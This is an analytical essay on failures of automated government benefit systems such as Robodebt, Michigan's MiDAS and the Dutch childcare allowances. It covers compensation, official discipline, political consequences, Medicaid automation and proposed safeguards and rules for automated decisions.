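This is good evidence, but it isn't from a randomized trial. States that agreed to host the team may have been more willing to change than those that didn't, and Farrell helped to evaluate a program he had worked on. He says the approach succeeded in all eight states, including Michigan, but the study's estimates cover four. The results also don't show how many people stayed enrolled after they no longer qualified, which a critic of automatic renewal would want to know.

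Earlier research was less encouraging. *Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic* linked automatic (ex parte) reviews to fewer people dropping out and returning, but also to shorter average coverage. Federal officials had also found by September 2023 that 30 states were doing these reviews incorrectly, according to TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses*.

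Extending the idea to people who have never applied is harder. *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, another guest post, by Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond, draws on 28 interviews, mostly with people who had promoted or built automatic enrollment. Interviewees described programs scattered across states and counties, and one expert spoke of making the same change 50 times in California alone. Agencies often lack the staff and money to build new systems. They also lack data, particularly on monthly income, or can't use another program's data because the programs' rules differ.

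The remaining obstacle is political. Some policymakers don't regard missed benefits as a problem, and several interviewees feared that immigration authorities would use data that had been gathered to help people. That fear is reasonable, and because of it, one agency's punitive use of data can make it harder for another agency to build a helpful default.

### Work requirements

States will soon have to try to apply this under pressure. From January 2027, they must check that adults in Medicaid's expansion group, who qualify mainly because of low income, spend 80 hours a month on work, study, community service or a similar activity (McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues, *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). They must also recheck eligibility every six months. Farrell expects around 5 million people to lose coverage, most of them because of paperwork. DOGE has replaced the federal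 team that might have helped states.

Automation could verify many people without asking them for anything, but it will work best for those with steady jobs. A waiter's quarterly wage total does not show whether he met the requirement in each month. Robodebt filled the same gap with an average.

Six state agencies have committed to using AI to help carry out Medicaid work requirements and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully*, which summarizes an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy. They think AI is well suited to reading a scanned payslip but much less suited to judging whether someone is too ill to work. Thirty states plan to stay with their existing vendors. Sixteen of those use a company whose earlier Medicaid software made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal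 Trade Commission.

Mello and Nagireddy worry more generally about the financial incentives. From 2029, states with an eligibility error rate above 3 percent face penalties for keeping ineligible people enrolled, but this rule doesn't penalize them for wrongly removing eligible people. Officials will therefore have a good reason to require the software to be very certain before it approves someone.

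### Punitive and helpful defaults

All of these programs had bad data, and the consequences depended on how each program handled it. Michigan made a fraud finding when a person's records didn't match and they didn't answer a questionnaire. In an ex parte renewal, a mismatch leads the state to send the person a form, which gives them a chance to explain before the state takes anything from them.

But someone who doesn't return the form loses coverage by default, just as someone who ignored MiDAS lost their case. Automatic renewal helps people whose data the state can match, and leaves everyone else with much the same burden of proof as before. It is likely to miss people with irregular work and several addresses, who were also the most exposed to Robodebt.

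A generous default stops being generous if the government can reverse it years later. Gregory Saltzman of Michigan opened a new unemployment claim without completing the work registration that the rules required. The agency kept paying him for months, then accused him of fraud for taking the money. Dutch parents who received allowances in advance had a similar experience. The helpful defaults Moynihan supports therefore need to come with a limit on recovering payments, at least when the state made the mistake.

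On the whole, these cases support his view that the direction of the default matters more than how sophisticated the technology is. They are much weaker evidence of how often automation goes wrong. MiDAS and the Dutch benefits system are famous because they failed so badly, and the Medicaid study looked at an intervention that its participants already believed had worked. Undark noted in 2020 that nearly half of US states had modernized their unemployment systems, and that many of the updates made it easier to claim. A fairer test would compare how often fraud findings survived an independent review in all of those states, including the ones that never made the news. If several had punitive defaults and low error rates, Moynihan would have to rely more on his moral objection to those defaults than on their record.

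## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong, and would his safeguards help?

When an automated decision is wrong, an agency can correct it, the state can compensate the person it hurt, officials can face punishment, and politicians can lose power. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, correction and compensation came years late, and taxpayers paid for them. A few officials were disciplined, and most of the politicians kept their careers.

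### Correction and compensation

Refunding the waiter's false debt corrects the decision but doesn't make up for the car he sold to pay it. After Australia gave up averaging, it refunded or cancelled most of the debts, but compensating people took two class-action settlements.

The first settlement, in 2021, provided much less new money than the reported totals suggest. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) put it at A$1.2 billion and Moynihan at A$1.8 billion, but those totals include refunds and cancelled debts, which the government never had a right to. The new money was A$112 million including legal costs, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest. If divided equally, that is less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid.

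The royal commission then published thousands of documents, which let the claimants add a far more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government settled before any court ruled on that claim. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and approved a further A$475 million in compensation that June, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs.

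Someone who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without evidence, or ask for an individual assessment and get up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Someone who never repaid anything has to show a loss to get A$1,000. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first debts.

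The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, so most of it is money that people never owed.

People had to register by May 2026 to get anything from the second settlement. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, whereas Beach counts about 433,000 who received unlawful debts. Some of the others may have wanted nothing more to do with Robodebt. But the government sent its notices by post, email, text or online inbox. Many people had already missed such notices under Robodebt, and in both cases anyone who didn't respond lost out by default.

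Michigan took a similar path. In early 2017 the unemployment agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to stop making fraud findings by computer alone and to review the old ones. It refunded roughly $21 million, but the settlement included no damages. Claimants sought damages in a state case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they could not sue it for money, but in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after MiDAS went live.

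The Dutch government was more generous. It offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, so that people would not have to prove every loss before getting help. That was more than some parents had lost, but too little for those who had lost a home or a business, many of whom have waited years for an assessment of their actual damage. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied, the government had recognized around 40,000 as victims, and the cost had grown to many times the first estimate of about €500 million. It is hard to both pay quickly and check claims carefully at that scale, which is a good reason to stop a harmful system early.

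### Discipline and corruption findings

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but those who had left could not be demoted. Moynihan points out that officials who had kept bad news from their political superiors ended up in trouble for it.

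The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: five officials and Scott Morrison, the social services minister who signed the original brief and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption body first declined to investigate on the grounds that the royal commission had already explored their conduct fully, Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticized how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

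In March 2026, NACC reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime, and key admissions to its own investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. NACC's powers helped it establish what happened but did little to get anyone punished.

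The commission cleared Morrison of corruption. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realize that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said it had also cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled cabinet. The Greens complained that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free" (The Point, 2026). That somewhat understates the disciplinary findings, but no one has been prosecuted.

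The Australian inquiries named people in great detail, so the computer didn't hide who was responsible. The inquiries struggled to assign blame for a bad rule that many people had approved, and the corruption findings were against two people who had lied about it. An official who honestly believed in averaging could do just as much damage without being corrupt.

Sanctions were lighter elsewhere. Michigan moved the head of its unemployment agency to another job in early 2017. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another.

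### The political price

Moynihan claims that politicians underestimate the political risk of automation failure. He bases this on two cases: Robodebt, which damaged Australia's coalition, and the childcare scandal, which brought down the Dutch government.

The elections give his argument less support. Australia's coalition won in May 2019 with Robodebt still running and Morrison as prime minister. It stopped averaging incomes six months later and lost office only in 2022, when voters had many other complaints. Many of the worst facts came out after the 2019 election, so that result may reflect only how little voters knew.

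Dutch voters knew a great deal about the scandal before the election. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of parents, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. Two months later his party came first in the election again and gained a seat. The same four parties eventually formed the next government, again led by Rutte. The pandemic may have helped him, as it helped other incumbents at the time. The scandal did end Lodewijk Asscher's leadership of the opposition Labour Party. Asscher, a former social affairs minister, quit the day before the cabinet fell.

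Michigan Governor Rick Snyder won re-election in 2014, before most people had heard of MiDAS. His party lost the governorship in 2018, but by then the poisoning of Flint's water supply was a much bigger scandal than MiDAS.

Moynihan has no comparison of what politicians expected with what they suffered, so he can't show that they underestimate the risk. These cases suggest that a minister who thinks mainly about the next election may be judging it fairly well. But governments as a whole do seem to have underestimated the cost. A Labor government is now paying most of the compensation for a scheme that its opponents created, which gives future ministers little reason to be careful.

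### Moynihan's safeguards

Moynihan's seven safeguards include the legal basis, the pilot or early assessment, and the second review and appeal that he drew from Robodebt. He also calls for feedback loops, a measured balance between fraud reduction and other goals, and a ban on impossible burdens of proof. Finally, he says politicians should demand clear briefings on the risk of failure, which officials should update as results come in.

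Requiring a legal basis would have stopped Robodebt in the form cabinet approved, but would have done little for Dutch parents, because the highest court upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. Measuring the right things might have helped in all three places. By Moynihan's account, officials judged Robodebt by gross savings, which grew with every false debt. Checking a random sample of debts by hand each month would have shown them roughly what share were false.

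The demand for frank briefing conflicts with ministers' incentives. Morrison's defense was in effect that his department had misled him, and the anti-corruption commission largely accepted it. A minister who asks hard questions and gets honest answers loses that defense. Requiring ministers to sign a statement that they had seen the legal advice and the error rate would help, since they could then be held to it.

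Pilots and feedback loops need something similar, because Moynihan doesn't specify who must act on a warning. Robodebt's managers ignored both their pilots and their staff. An agency could agree beforehand to stop if, say, more than a fifth of people failed to respond, and could give staff a way to report faults to someone outside the department.

He admits to "a potential irony" in asking for more process to reduce burdens. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because most of the extra work would fall on the agency. Someone has to find out when the waiter lost his job, and an agency that can make his employer hand over the payslips can do that more easily than he can. But the work costs money, and a government that automated to save money will be tempted to do it badly.

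### When the reviewer trusts the computer

A common objection to second reviews is that people tend to defer to machines. The law professors Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo raise it in their work on the automated state, as part of a broader worry that agencies are giving up the expertise that justified their power. A reviewer who has many cases to clear quickly and can already see the system's answer has little reason to disagree with it.

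Ben Green, who like Moynihan works at the University of Michigan, takes the objection further. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. He proposes that before a system goes live, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public should be able to examine both.

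This objection applies most strongly to the second review among Moynihan's safeguards. It also applies to appeals if the person hearing them has only the information the computer used. Michigan's investigators are a fair example, given how many of their fraud findings the agency later reversed. A reviewer who calls the waiter's employer is in a much better position, because the call produces new evidence. So the useful question about any review is whether the reviewer has the time and power to gather such evidence.

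The objection is much weaker against the kind of human in the loop Moynihan wants, since staff can warn that a system is failing without being better than the computer at deciding each case. Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer, could see what was wrong with Robodebt's process without knowing the true income of everyone it billed. But someone who approves cases all day without hearing how they turned out won't spot a pattern, so an agency that wants warnings has to show its staff the results of appeals.

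### What current rules require

The main US federal rules are in a memo, M-25-21, that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, including decisions about access to important benefits. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test each system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, take feedback from users and the public, and give affected people access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

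That covers a good part of Moynihan's list, though it doesn't directly address the burden of proof. The bigger gap is the memo's definition of AI, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt and MiDAS both worked that way, so an American agency could build either one without triggering these requirements. Moynihan's broader definition of automation would cover both. The memo also binds only federal agencies, not the states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid. Agencies can waive some requirements, and a later administration can replace the memo, as this administration replaced its predecessor's.

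Australia has fewer rules than one might expect after Robodebt. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. It wanted "a clear path" to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and published algorithms that independent experts could check, as quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The government agreed to consider the recommendation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions.

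In July 2026 the government was still promising to "develop a framework", according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. That September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill. A machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments, explanations to those affected, a public register of systems and audits by the Ombudsman. The bill would come close to meeting Moynihan's tests, but bills from independents rarely pass. A more modest change will take effect on December 10, 2026, when agencies must start describing their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department, but few people who get a debt notice will think to look there.

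Meanwhile, automation may be spreading. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, writes that an August 2026 law on Australia's disability insurance scheme lets a computer program make decisions and removes a right of appeal. Weisenberger is a fierce critic of the law and reports denials about the role of automation, so it would be wise to wait to see how the agency uses its powers. If the description is right, the law fails Moynihan's last test.

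### Who should be legally responsible?

Under Australia's main statute for challenging government decisions in court, judges have held that a decision involves a person's mental process. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) warns that a fully automated decision may therefore not count as one, which would give agencies a perverse reason to remove people from the process. There are other routes to court, and Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt did reach court. Still, even a reviewer who approves everything could have some value, since the person affected can then challenge the approval.

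The legal scholar Michele Gilman argued in 2026 that existing US due process law is inadequate for automated decisions. American courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing what he stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what the safeguards would cost the government. The waiter knows what he stands to lose, but he can't say how often the system is wrong unless the agency tells him, and a court that looks only at his case may never find out.

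Michigan complicates the argument because the law already forbade much of what MiDAS did. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claims against individual unemployment officials, because it considered the right to notice and a hearing well established. Claimants mainly lacked a quick way to enforce the law, and it was unclear until *Bauserman* whether the state would have to pay damages. New duties to disclose error rates would help with enforcement. A clear right to compensation would help with damages, and might also get the attention of a finance ministry that is counting on the savings.

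Other proposals focus on how governments build and run these systems. AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) describes Ng's case for stronger management controls inside agencies, alongside courts and political oversight. Such controls could catch a bad rule before it affected anyone, but in Robodebt managers shelved the warnings.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are more hopeful. They argue that public institutions could build accountable AI by developing models in the open instead of depending on a few companies. Outsiders could then inspect a benefits system more easily, and an agency would find it harder to blame its vendor or claim that the system's workings are a trade secret. Open development would not by itself have stopped Robodebt, whose faulty rule came from within the government.
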